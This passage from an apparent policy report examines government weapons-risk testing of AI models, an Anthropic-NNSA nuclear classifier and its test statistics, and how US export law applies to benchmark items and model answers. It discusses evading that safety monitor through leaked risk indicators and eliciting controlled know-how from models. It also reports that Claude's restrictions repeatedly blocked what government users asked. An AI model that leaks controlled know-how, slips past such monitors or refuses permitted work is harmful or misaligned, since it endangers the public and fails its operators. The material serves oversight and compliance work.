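CAISI has the widest set of agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which SecureBio also asks for. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI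 had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

Under the 2024 division of labour, CAISI could arrange access to a model and test it for chemical and biological risks, while the NNSA was responsible for nuclear questions. A company could therefore have a CAISI testing agreement in force without its model ever having been tested on classified nuclear items based on Restricted Data.

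### From red-teaming to a classifier

The most concrete public product of the NNSA's work is a classifier, a program that labels conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects as either concerning or benign. Anthropic announced it in August 2025.

The NNSA's staff had by then spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They used that experience to write a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation about developing weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic's team, which used it to build a classifier.

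In the Device W example, an indicator might be a user asking how to alter part of a weapon to suit a particular operating condition. The indicator would leave out Component B, Condition K and Adjustment J, but an engineer without a clearance could still use it to recognise a suspicious question without knowing the answer.

Anthropic and the NNSA then tested the classifier on artificial, or synthetic, prompts, which protected both the privacy of Claude's users and the NNSA's secrets. The NNSA supplied a few prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked the labels. Anthropic then made changes, and the two repeated the process.

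This arrangement worked around the "no comment" rule because the NNSA's experts only had to say whether a question was worrying, never whether a technical claim was true.

### What the test figures imply

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. It mislabeled the other 5.2% of harmful prompts as benign. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first misreported this figure as the share of harmless conversations that the classifier had flagged.

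Anthropic did not give the mix of harmful and benign prompts, but the three figures determine it. Since there were no false alarms, every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. Errors made up 3.8% of all prompts, and they also made up 5.2% of the harmful ones. If *h* is the harmful share of the whole set, then:

0.052 × *h* = 0.038, so *h* ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the test prompts were therefore harmful. A set of 300 would contain roughly 219 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 11, and about 80 benign ones.

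Eighty benign conversations are a small sample on which to base a claim of no false alarms. If the classifier's true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance that it flags none of the 80 is (1 − *p*)^80, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.7%. At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out false-positive rates above about 3.7%, but not lower ones. The detection rate is also uncertain, with a range of about 91% to 97%.

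A rate of 3.7% would be tolerable if most nuclear conversations were harmful, as they were in the test. In real use nearly all of them come from students, journalists and people who have just watched a film. Imagine 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects, of which 100 are really concerning (both numbers are invented). The classifier catches about 95 of the 100. What happens to the other 99,900 depends on the false-positive rate:

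| True false-positive rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 3,700 | about 1 in 40 |
| 0.1% | about 100 | about half |
| 0% | none | all |

All three rows are consistent with the published test. To rule out a false-alarm rate above 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms. The overall accuracy figure is even less useful, because a program that never flagged anything would classify about 99.9% of these conversations correctly.

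The calculation also assumes that real conversations resemble the synthetic ones, but the real ones turned out to be messier. Anthropic deployed the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, then identified them as harmless. The false-positive rate on real traffic is therefore above zero, but Anthropic gave no count that would allow it to be calculated.

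Anthropic also reported that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts sent to Claude by some of its own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but an openly alarming prompt is easier to catch than a project split into 50 routine engineering questions. It is also unclear whether the 94.8% came from fresh prompts or from ones Anthropic had already used to improve the classifier. If the prompts were reused, the figure would somewhat overstate the classifier's performance.

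The classifier can still be worth running if a human or a second program reviews each flag, because it cuts 100,000 conversations down to fewer than 4,000. But only one flag in 40 is correct, so "96% accurate" is a poor guide to how the filter performs on real users.

### Khlaaf's objections

According to the AI Now Institute, Heidy Khlaaf sees Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon as a magic trick and security theatre. She doubts that a model trained without nuclear secrets needs a filter for them.

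She may well be right about the detailed design of a weapon. But someone who wants a nuclear or radiological weapon also has to obtain material, equipment and money, and much of the knowledge this requires is unclassified. OpenAI listed securing nuclear and radiological material among the things it wanted to evaluate with the Department of Energy. A classifier can also be useful when Claude can't give correct answers, because a conversation in which someone persistently tries to design a weapon is still worth noticing.

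Her premise also needs retesting as models get better at reasoning. This requires people with security clearances, which is the best argument for the NNSA's involvement.

Her objection is strongest against relying too much on a good result. If NNSA staff question a model for a month and learn nothing alarming, the model may lack hazardous knowledge, or the staff may have asked the wrong questions. An old model's lack of such knowledge is also weak evidence that the same questions, or a classifier developed from them, would catch hazardous answers from a more capable successor.

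Khlaaf also objects that such partnerships give lightly regulated private companies access to sensitive national security data. Anthropic and the NNSA built the classifier in a way that partly addresses this objection. Government staff did the classified testing, Anthropic received a list that the NNSA had judged fit to share, and invented prompts took the place of secret ones.

Some of the worry remains, because a list of what weapons experts find suspicious would help someone avoid suspicion. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, and the indicators could leak from any company that adopts it. The alternative is for every developer to guess at its own list, which would protect the NNSA's knowledge but leave it unused.

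### What a reader can conclude from withheld results

If a developer announces a government nuclear evaluation but withholds the result, the public learns very little. How much it learns depends on what the developer would have done if the result had been different.

A reader might think there is a 10% chance that a new model would give serious help with a nuclear weapon. If the developer then announces only that the NNSA has tested the model, and would have announced the same thing after any result, the reader should still think the chance is 10%.

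If a bad result would have stopped the release four times out of five, a dangerous model would reach the market only one time in five. A reader who sees this model on sale can then lower the estimated chance that it is dangerous to about 2% (0.02 ÷ 0.92). The estimate falls only because we assume that a bad result would have had consequences. The 2024 memorandum provided for a recommendation to the President, which is much weaker than a power to stop a release.

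A company's silence about classified test results is weaker evidence of bad results than silence about ordinary ones. Suspicion is often reasonable with ordinary tests, because a company would probably find a way to publish good news. But a detailed report of a classified test gives information away even if the model passed, because a list of the questions it failed would show what weapons experts think matters. The classifier also reveals little about what the NNSA found, since an agency would want a filter whether it had seen alarming answers or was merely being careful.

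Readers of the nuclear evaluations lack the kind of detail that Anthropic has published for biology. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the scale on which experts rated the model's uplift, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. These details let readers see that the experts disagreed and question the company's conclusion that it has kept the risk low.

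The same card's summary of findings has entries for chemical and biological weapons and for autonomous behaviour, but none for nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven points the company considers most important, and none of them is about nuclear weapons either. The companies may still have run nuclear tests, since a summary covers what its writers think most pressing.

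Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) instead describes a single CBRN domain that includes nuclear information risks. When a developer reports on four kinds of weapon together, its overall conclusion can be sound even if most of the evidence is about biology, so readers need to check what evidence supports the nuclear part.

The o1 system card is still a good example of how to report nuclear evaluations. OpenAI concluded that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop nuclear or radiological weapons, and stated the limits of its evidence in the same passage, so readers can judge how far to trust the conclusion.

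A developer that has worked with the NNSA could ask for permission to disclose which model version the agency's staff tested and when, whether its safeguards were on, whether any items used Restricted Data, and whether the NNSA agrees with the company's public conclusion. These facts would not help anyone build a weapon. The date alone would be valuable, because the pilot's two models are more than two years old and a finding about them is almost no evidence about Claude Fable 5.2.

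### The 2026 break with Anthropic

The partnership also depended on good relations between Anthropic and the government. These collapsed in early 2026 because the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude and Anthropic refused to drop its rules against fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The dispute was unrelated to the nuclear evaluations.

Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that President Trump then directed federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk". An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its existing contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology.

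The 2024 memorandum separated testing models for danger to the public from deciding which ones the government should buy. The President's order, as Salem describes it, made no such distinction. The NNSA cannot test Claude without running it, so if it followed the order strictly, it would have to stop checking whether one of the world's most capable models could help someone build a nuclear bomb.

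In May, CAISI was still citing its renegotiated agreement with Anthropic. But in June, parts of the NSA lost access to Claude Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). The same month, the Commerce Department issued an export order barring foreign nationals from using two Claude models, then lifted it within weeks (AP, 2026, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*).

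The courts have not settled the matter either. Anthropic won one case in August, but on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on the company by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk in the Pentagon's own systems, partly because Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude but does not cover the Department of Energy's own decisions.

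The department does not appear to have announced its review's conclusions, although the six months ended around the start of September. It is therefore unclear whether the NNSA has tested any of the Claude models released since the order. Anthropic could keep running its existing classifier, but without the NNSA it could not get new indicators as models improve or have weapons experts check the labels.

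This weakness comes from the law as much as from politics. A company that has a dispute with a private evaluator such as SecureBio can hire another, but it has no alternative to the government for an evaluation that uses Restricted Data, because the government decides who may hold the answers.

### Classified benchmarking since June 2026

President Trump ordered a classified assessment on 2 June 2026, but section 3(a) of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* limits it to "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models", so it does not cover nuclear capabilities.

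Through this process, the Director of the NSA designates models as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing of new models. The Treasury, the Pentagon, Homeland Security and Commerce are among the departments it requires to build or advise on the system. The order does not name the Department of Energy, which could take part only under a general phrase about other agencies.

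The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that because the criteria are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will meet them. Nuclear evaluations have the same drawback. Hacking tests have the advantage that a tester can often show an attack works by running it against a practice system, without a secret answer key, which is not possible for a bomb design.

At the start of July, AP reported that officials had not yet fully developed the voluntary framework. Even under a finished version, a developer could give the NSA access to its model for a month, learn that the model falls below the threshold for a covered frontier model, and still have no government finding on whether the model could help someone build Device W.

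## When the information in a test item is export-controlled

Most chemical and biological test items, and many nuclear ones, contain no classified information. They can still contain controlled information, which is unclassified know-how that export law restricts. An evaluator therefore has to know which items are affected before choosing who will write and grade them.

### Technology and technical data

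The EAR defines "technology" as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item, according to DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's export control office. The information can take any form, including a table, a photograph or a conversation, so an answer key can qualify, and so can a grader's spoken explanation of why an answer is wrong.

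The ITAR's equivalent is "technical data". eCFR's *Technical data* defines this as information required to design, develop, produce, assemble, operate, repair, test, maintain or modify a "defense article", meaning an item on the United States Munitions List. The term also includes classified information about such articles, information covered by an invention secrecy order, and directly related software.

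For most entries that cover know-how, the EAR control information about a listed item only if it is "required", which the Bureau of Industry and Security limits to the portion "peculiarly responsible" for the characteristic that put the item on the list. In the Bureau's example, a product is controlled only if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. Technologies A, B and C allow a manufacturer to reach 399 MHz, and adding D and E allows it to reach 400 MHz, so only D and E are required technology.

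A pathogen has no such threshold. For entries of this kind, BIS gives the listed thing its ordinary dictionary meaning and treats know-how as required if it is peculiar to making that thing, even if it is minor. Keeping equipment sterile is essential for growing Organism X, but it is not peculiar to X because it is just as essential for growing yoghurt bacteria. Change C is peculiar to X because it solves a problem that arises only with X.

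### Which list applies

Know-how is controlled because of the thing it is about, so a team first looks for that thing on the State Department's Munitions List. If it is not there, the team checks the Commerce Control List, whose entries have codes such as 1C351. Anything that is subject to the EAR but not on the Commerce list falls into the residual category EAR99, which seldom needs a licence.

| Subject | Commerce Control List (EAR) | Munitions List (ITAR) |
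|---|---|---|
| Biological | 1C351 (human and animal pathogens, toxins), 1C353 (genetic elements and modified organisms), 1C354 (plant pathogens); know-how in 1E001 (development and production) and 1E351 (disposal) | Category XIV, toxicological agents |
| Chemical | 1C350 (precursor chemicals); know-how in 1E001, 1E350 (production facilities) and 1E351 | Category XIV |
| Nuclear | Entries controlled for nuclear nonproliferation, including know-how in 1E201 (use of certain materials and equipment) | Category XVI, nuclear weapons related articles |

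The Federal Register (2023) groups the biological entries with their know-how entries. It notes that the 43 members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological exports, control nearly all of these entries. The nuclear know-how entry appears in *Classification Details*, and the Munitions List categories appear in Aegis Space Law's *Reformatted U.S. Munitions List*.

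The entries for know-how refer to the entries for goods. When a BIS rule added 24 precursor chemicals to 1C350, know-how about those chemicals came under control at the same time. A test item can therefore become controlled even if no one changes it, so a set that a lawyer cleared two years ago needs another review.

For biology, the line between the two lists depends mainly on military purpose. Ordinary pathogens belong on the Commerce list. Category XIV covers agents that someone has designed or modified for military use, as Bloomfield and colleagues explain. According to the eCFR, it also covers some defensive work that the Pentagon funded, including certain vaccines, antibodies, test kits and software for modelling chemical or biological weapons, along with technical data directly related to any of these. A question about manufacturing one of the listed vaccines could therefore fall under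 ITAR, as could an exercise in which a model has to operate the modelling software.

Information in a nuclear test item that is not Restricted Data may still fall under the Energy Department's Part 810. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes from the EAR whatever the Energy Department, the State Department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission exclusively controls. The EAR apply to what remains.

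A team that cannot tell which list applies can ask DDTC for a formal ruling, called a "commodity jurisdiction determination" in Lexaris' *22 CFR Part 120*. BIS will also classify an item under its own list, but the team may not rely on that classification as proof that the item is under Commerce's jurisdiction.

### The exclusions

Information that meets one of the definitions is not controlled if an exclusion applies. The two regimes have similar exclusions, but they differ in details that matter to evaluators.

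Under the EAR, unclassified technology is "published" once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Making it available through libraries, open subscriptions, open conferences or public websites counts. So does sending a manuscript or dataset to a journal's reviewers, at home or abroad, if the authors intend it to become public on acceptance.

The EAR also exclude the results of fundamental research. This means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The researchers must intend to publish the result, but a journal does not have to accept it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The exclusion does not cover controlled know-how that a company provides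 so that the research can begin.

The ITAR exclude information in the "public domain", and CustomsMobile's *Public domain* reproduces the list of qualifying channels: bookshops and newsstands, open subscriptions, second-class mail, public libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States, public release after approval by the responsible government agency, and fundamental research at accredited American universities. They also exclude from technical data general scientific, mathematical or engineering principles "commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities". The EAR's list of exclusions has no matching phrase, but it covers information that a university releases in a catalogue course or an associated teaching laboratory.

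| Situation | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Someone posts the information on an open website | Published | Not a listed channel unless the responsible agency approves |
| A speaker presents it at an open conference in Geneva | Published | Not a listed channel |
| An author sends a draft to a foreign peer reviewer | Published, if the author intends publication | Not a listed channel |
| A nonprofit discovers it and plans to publish | Fundamental research, if the nonprofit accepted no restrictions | Not fundamental research, because the nonprofit is not a university |

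Suppose a nonprofit in Boston posts a laboratory finding about Organism X on its website. The EAR treat the finding as published, so a foreign colleague may read it. If the same finding were about a version of Organism X modified for military use, the ITAR would apply, and neither posting the finding online nor its origin in the nonprofit's research would clearly exempt it.

The ITAR does not list websites without access controls among its public domain sources. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* tells its researchers that such websites count, but according to the Export Law Blog, DDTC has in the past taken the position that pictures on the internet were not in the public domain. An evaluator who finds an ITAR-related fact only on a website would do well to look for a library copy.

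The fundamental research exclusion is a poor fit for private test sets, because a result becomes subject to the EAR once researchers decide to keep it restricted. The exclusion can still apply after some kinds of review before publication. A sponsor may check a draft for its own proprietary information, similar to the check SecureBio offers developers. Researchers also keep the exclusion if they volunteer for a government review and release the work in line with its outcome.

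### Three items

The following items use placeholders throughout, and Organism X is an ordinary pathogen on the Commerce list.

The first item asks what Nutrient N does for Organism X. The reference answer, Role R, is in undergraduate textbooks. It counts as published under the EAR because anyone can read it in a library. It would also be uncontrolled under the ITAR, even for the military version, because bookshops and libraries are listed channels and Role R is probably a commonly taught principle. This reasoning covers only what is in the textbook. If the grading rule warns of Mistake M, which the item's author learned about in a company laboratory, the warning needs to be checked separately.

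The second asks for a complete procedure for growing Organism X. The author built the reference answer, Procedure Q, from 40 papers. Each of its ten steps appears in at least one paper, but the papers disagree about three steps, and the author used years of experience to pick the versions that work.

The ten steps of Procedure Q are published, but the author's choices among competing versions may still be controlled. This seems the better reading of the EAR, because its definition of technology covers any necessary information, and knowing which paper to believe is often necessary. Nobody has published the information "use Version 2 of Step 6, because Version 1 fails", and it may also be the part "peculiarly responsible" for success, like technologies D and E in the BIS example. A lawyer could argue instead that Procedure Q is just ten published facts in a row, since Part 1045 expressly lets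 the Energy Department classify a compilation of public facts and the EAR's definitions contain no equivalent. If a review article already recommends the same three choices, the problem disappears. A careful author would therefore keep a citation for every choice as well as every step, and treat any choice without one as controlled until a lawyer has looked at it.

The third item is about Problem P, and its answer, Change C, is know-how that a company keeps unpublished for commercial reasons. It is therefore neither published information nor fundamental research, and no exclusion applies. If Change C is peculiar to producing Organism X, the EAR control it under 1E001. If it would work equally well for any bacterium, it is probably not "required" for the listed one and falls outside that entry. Rewording the answer or getting the company's permission to use it in a private evaluation would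 not change its status, but permission to publish it could.

### Whether publishing a benchmark frees its contents

Posting a whole benchmark on an open website, answers included, generally removes its contents from control under the EAR. In questions and answers printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), BIS explained that the rules did not cover technology made public by the transaction itself. Those questions and answers are no longer part of the regulation, but the current definition of "published" leads to the same result.

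A benchmark counts as published only if the team is free to publish it and the release is unrestricted. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* gives a non-disclosure agreement as an example of what would prevent the team from publishing freely. To keep questions out of training data, many evaluators would rather make users register and promise not to repost them. That promise restricts further dissemination, so the benchmark may not count as published. A canary string does not cause this problem because it does not restrict what users may do with the questions.

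The EAR may require a licence before an evaluator emails Change C to one foreign grader, yet they would let the same evaluator, if free to publish it, post it publicly online. BIS closed this gap for computer files that let a machine make a gun by writing an exception, so those files stay under the EAR even after someone posts them online. The definition has no such exception for information about pathogens or chemicals, which leaves the decision to withhold it largely to the evaluator's judgement.

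Under the ITAR, posting a benchmark without approval does not clearly release its contents from control. In *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), the State Department tried to settle the matter by proposing new definitions of "public domain" and several other terms. The Export Law Blog called the new definition of "public domain" a Catch-22, because information on the internet would be in the public domain except when someone had put it there without prior approval from DDTC or one of three other agencies. BIS revised its own definitions as part of the same reform, and its version, which counts posting on public websites as publication, took effect in 2016. As of February 2026, the State Department's definition contains neither the proposed exception nor any mention of the internet.

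The constitutional objection to the State Department's position is that requiring approval before publication is a prior restraint, as Judge Warren's order against *The Progressive* was. Courts have come close to deciding this question for export rules but have not. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals panel held in 1999 that licensing the publication of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never issued another. In *Defense Distributed v. Department of State*, another appeals court refused in 2016 to let a company post gun files while its lawsuit continued, because of the harm that posting might do. The court did not decide the First Amendment question, and the two sides settled in 2018.

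Mark and Scher extend the argument to AI. They treat a language model as a tool that people use and conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the text it produces. They also conclude that limiting the public's access to a model would be an administrative prior restraint. An evaluator who wanted to publish an ITAR-related benchmark would have a serious constitutional argument, but would have to risk a penalty to test it. The argument is probably weaker for private transfers, since sending an answer key to one contractor abroad looks less like public speech.

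### Controlled answers from public training data

The case for treating some of a model's answers as controlled has four premises, most of which Just Security defends:

1. The definitions of technology and technical data depend on what the information is for, whoever or whatever produced it.
2. Models can produce information that fits those definitions.
3. An exclusion for published information covers what someone has published. It does not extend to new conclusions drawn from it.
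4. Giving an answer to one user does not publish it.

If all four are true, an answer can be controlled even though every document in the training data was public.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since neither definition mentions an author. The evidence for the second premise is the Law Reform Institute's test, in which models from all four American developers produced information that would probably count as technical data. The questions covered several categories of the Munitions List, and the expert who took part had previously analysed for DDTC whether particular items belonged on the list.

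The institute presents this as a proof of concept, and it supports little beyond that. The institute doesn't report how often models produced such information, so a model that did so once in a thousand answers would look the same as one that did so every time. It kept the categories secret to avoid guiding misuse, so outsiders cannot repeat the test or tell whether it covered chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much more capable.

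Nobody built anything from the answers to check them, which matters legally as well as practically. Technical data is information *required* to make or use a defense article. Instructions that do not work are not required for anything, so a confident but wrong answer might not be technical data. This is a good objection to the second premise for any single answer, but it is harder to rely on for a whole test, because a team would have to find out which dangerous answers were correct.

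The third premise is the most contested. Critics can argue that a model only rearranges what it has read, and that a conclusion any competent specialist could draw from the library should count as published. Just Security responds by quoting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who described such models as "a reasoning engine, not a fact database". The same issue arises in Procedure Q, where the author is human. The exclusions don't mention information that a reader could have worked out, so the premise seems to hold for an answer that settles a question on which the public sources disagree, but not for one that only summarises them. Under the ITAR, even a summary might be a problem if the model learned the facts from websites.

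One objection to the fourth premise has some force for ordinary chatbots but none for most safety testing, where the evaluator often uses an unreleased model with its filters switched off and the public could not get the same answer by asking. The objection is that a popular chatbot works rather like a public library. If anyone who asks about Problem P gets Change C, then Change C is available to the public in every practical sense. Just Security replies that each answer is written for one recipient, while both exclusions require broad distribution.

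So the conclusion holds for at least some answers, but it is hard to tell which. Just Security estimates that deciding whether information is controlled typically takes an expert hours. At two hours per answer, one person would need 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work, to check a test with 300 open-ended answers. A team with as little time as SecureBio had for GPT-6.2 Astra has little choice but to treat every detailed answer as controlled and limit who reads it.

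### Who exports an answer

If an American model gives controlled information to a foreign user, someone has exported it. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority "to determine and control" the sending of items abroad. A Just Security analysis concludes that this is most plausibly the company that developed and deployed the model, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards to install. The company could still face civil liability even if it showed that the user had tricked the model. The analysis covers only models that run on the developer's own systems, not those that anyone can download, which raise separate questions.

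A foreign user might need authorisation even if, as Just Security also reasons, the user is the recipient and so cannot be the "exporter". A separate EAR provision requires the same authorisation for any act that causes a release of technology "to yourself or another person" as for an export to that person. This could apply to a British evaluator who elicits Change C from an American model.

Responsibility for an export-controlled answer can pass from the developer to the evaluator. If an American evaluator receives the answer lawfully and forwards the transcript to a grader in Toronto, the evaluator has made a new export, and the developer may not know about it. Their contract should specify who checks transcripts before they leave the country.

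Bloomfield and colleagues also point out that a company that might be liable for every controlled answer its public model gives has a strong interest in testing the model to find those answers first. The rules slow an evaluation down, but this liability makes it more valuable to the company that commissions it.

### Guidance from the agencies

Like Just Security, Bloomfield and colleagues noted the lack of guidance from BIS and DDTC, and in December 2025 they asked both agencies for guidance on biosecurity evaluations. The EAR's definitions of publication, export and release as of 17 August 2026 do not mention AI outputs, and neither does the ITAR's definition of technical data from the same week. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order on two Claude models restricted who could use them, which is a separate issue from whether a particular answer is export-controlled.

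Agencies can also give guidance without changing a regulation, by posting answers to common questions or replying privately to a company. An evaluator could request a ruling on a specific transcript, but the ruling would not cover the new answers the model would produce the next time the team ran the test.

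## Which people may write, read and run a controlled item

Under export law, team members who are US persons may see unclassified controlled information without a licence, while foreign persons may need one.

### US persons and foreign persons

A US person is a citizen, a permanent resident (green card holder) or a protected person, such as a refugee or someone with asylum. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, apply the deemed-export rules to everyone else in the country, including tourists, students, researchers and diplomats. Length of stay does not matter, so an engineer who has spent nine years in California on temporary work visas is still a foreign person.

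Organisations are also classed as US or foreign persons. According to the University of Pittsburgh's trade compliance guidance, a company incorporated in the United States is a US person, while foreign governments and their agencies are foreign persons. Britain's AI safety institute is therefore a foreign person, even if it works closely with American developers. US-person status alone doesn't give anyone access to Restricted Data, which requires a security clearance.

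The FAQs require a licence for a deemed export only when the team intends to release controlled know-how to a foreign national in the United States and sending the same know-how to that person's home country would need a licence. Many deemed exports meet only the first condition, so they do not need a licence.

The deemed export rule covers releases to foreign persons but not from them. A Canadian virologist who writes an item from her own unpublished work and gives it to an American colleague has not made a deemed export. Her colleague makes one if he corrects her answer key using his own controlled know-how and sends it back to her.

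Running a test can expose someone to more controlled information than writing it. Just Security warns about this risk inside AI companies, where foreign employees use internal models that may be more capable than the public ones and have fewer safeguards. An engineer hired only to run the software could therefore see a controlled answer on her screen, even if she has never seen the answer key.

### Several citizenships or residences

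The EAR and the ITAR assign nationality differently. Under the EAR's definition of an export, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, a release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR's definition, *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*, it counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. The ITAR definition refers to citizenship, although some university guidance describes the test as country of birth.

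The FAQs give the example of an Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of the United Kingdom. Under the EAR, he counts as British, even when he visits Germany or the United States. If he becomes a British citizen and keeps his Indian citizenship, he still counts as British because his British citizenship is more recent. When someone's status is unclear, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties.

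The EAR and the ITAR treat a change of citizenship differently, and the difference can decide whether a researcher may join a project. If a Chinese virologist becomes a Canadian citizen, the EAR treat her as Canadian, which often removes the need for a licence. Under the ITAR, releasing information to her is an export to both Canada and China, even if she has given up her Chinese citizenship. An employer that handles ITAR information therefore has to ask about past citizenships, which usually don't matter under the EAR.

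### One item in a California office

The EAR control Change C, the unpublished answer to the item about Problem P, under entry 1E001. Five people in a California office will work on the item: a US citizen, a green-card holder, a Canadian, a Briton and an Indian. The last three have work visas and have never been citizens or permanent residents of any other country.

US citizens and green-card holders need no licence. For everyone else, the team looks up the item's reason for control in the Commerce Control List. Bureau of Industry and Security guidance explains that each reason corresponds to a column in the Commerce Country Chart. An X in that column on a country's row means that an export to that country needs a licence.

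Change C falls under "CB Column 2", for chemical and biological weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.2 Proliferation of chemical and biological weapons* requires a licence under this column for every country outside the Australia Group. Canada and the United Kingdom are members. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Updates EAR with Latest Australia Group (AG) Decisions* (2018) reports that India joined in January 2018 and that the bureau removed the X from India's row. All five people may therefore write, read and run the item without a licence.

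The result would be different if the item's answer were about one of two toxins that the Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts, here called Toxin T. Know-how for producing these toxins falls under Column 1 rather than Column 2. Column 1 requires a licence for every country, including close allies, so the Canadian, the Briton and the Indian would each need one.

If the answer were instead technical data about a version of Organism X modified for military use, the ITAR would apply, and all three would need authorisation from DDTC. The ITAR have some exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, but Bloomfield and colleagues point out that these exclude controlled information about biological agents.

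| Person | Organism X, ordinary pathogen (EAR) | Toxin T (EAR) | Organism X modified for military use (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No licence | No licence | No authorisation |
| Green-card holder | No licence | No licence | No authorisation |
| Canadian | No licence | BIS licence | DDTC authorisation |
| Briton | No licence | BIS licence | DDTC authorisation |
| Indian | No licence | BIS licence | DDTC authorisation |

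The first column of results dates only from 8 December 2023. Before then, know-how about the listed pathogens was also under Column 1, so the Canadian would have needed a licence for Change C. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) explains the decision to move most of these entries. In 2021 the bureau approved about 1,000 applications to send such items to Australia Group members and denied none.

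All five people in this office come from favoured countries. A Chinese colleague would need a licence even for the ordinary version of the item, and BIS would review the application under additional rules for China. For a Russian colleague, BIS would start from a policy of denial.

A person's employer can matter as well as their nationality. The FAQs describe an Indian on sabbatical from an organisation on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that face special restrictions. Because he still works for that organisation, any release to him counts as a release to it and needs a licence, even if the know-how could otherwise go to India without one. This does not apply to former employees.

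The rules on nuclear know-how might treat the Indian and the Canadian differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S.-India Major Defense Partners* notes that India belongs to three of the four international export control groups. It has not joined the fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. That group has its own column in the bureau's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, so the team would have to look up a nuclear item separately. It would also have to check the Energy Department's Part 810.

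### Lawful ways to include foreign colleagues

Recruiting from Australia Group countries is the easiest route for most biological items and many chemical ones, but it does not cover the two toxins or anything under the ITAR. If the Briton forwards Change C to a colleague in a country outside the group, that transfer needs its own licence.

License Exception GOV covers some transfers to foreign ministries, government agencies and international organisations. The recipient must be working with the United States or an allied government on counterproliferation or biodefence, and must use the know-how for official purposes. A government testing institute might qualify, but a foreign nonprofit evaluator or an individual employee of an AI company generally would not.

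Other transfers need a licence application. BIS denies the licence if the transfer would make a "material contribution" to chemical or biological weapons. It considers the stated purpose, the recipient's reliability and ability to store the material securely, and the risk of diversion. A serious evaluator should do well on most of these points. BIS estimates that completing an application takes 29.4 minutes.

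The slow part is getting a first authorisation, which takes a month or more from either agency. Bloomfield and colleagues note that competition pushes companies to finish an evaluation within weeks. If SecureBio had applied for a licence the day it got access to GPT-6.2 Astra and waited 30 days, it would have received the licence eight days after the model went on sale.

Both agencies can issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named foreign parties. A company that plans to test every new model can apply long before the next one is ready, so the delay need not recur. This works well for permanent staff but less well for a specialist hired at short notice because an early result looked odd. The authorisation also has to specify the information, which is difficult when nobody knows what the model will write. An applicant would probably have to describe broad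 categories of know-how and hope that the model's answers stay within them.

A technology control plan sets out how an organisation keeps controlled information away from people who may not have it. BIS sometimes requires one with a licence application, and looks for six elements:

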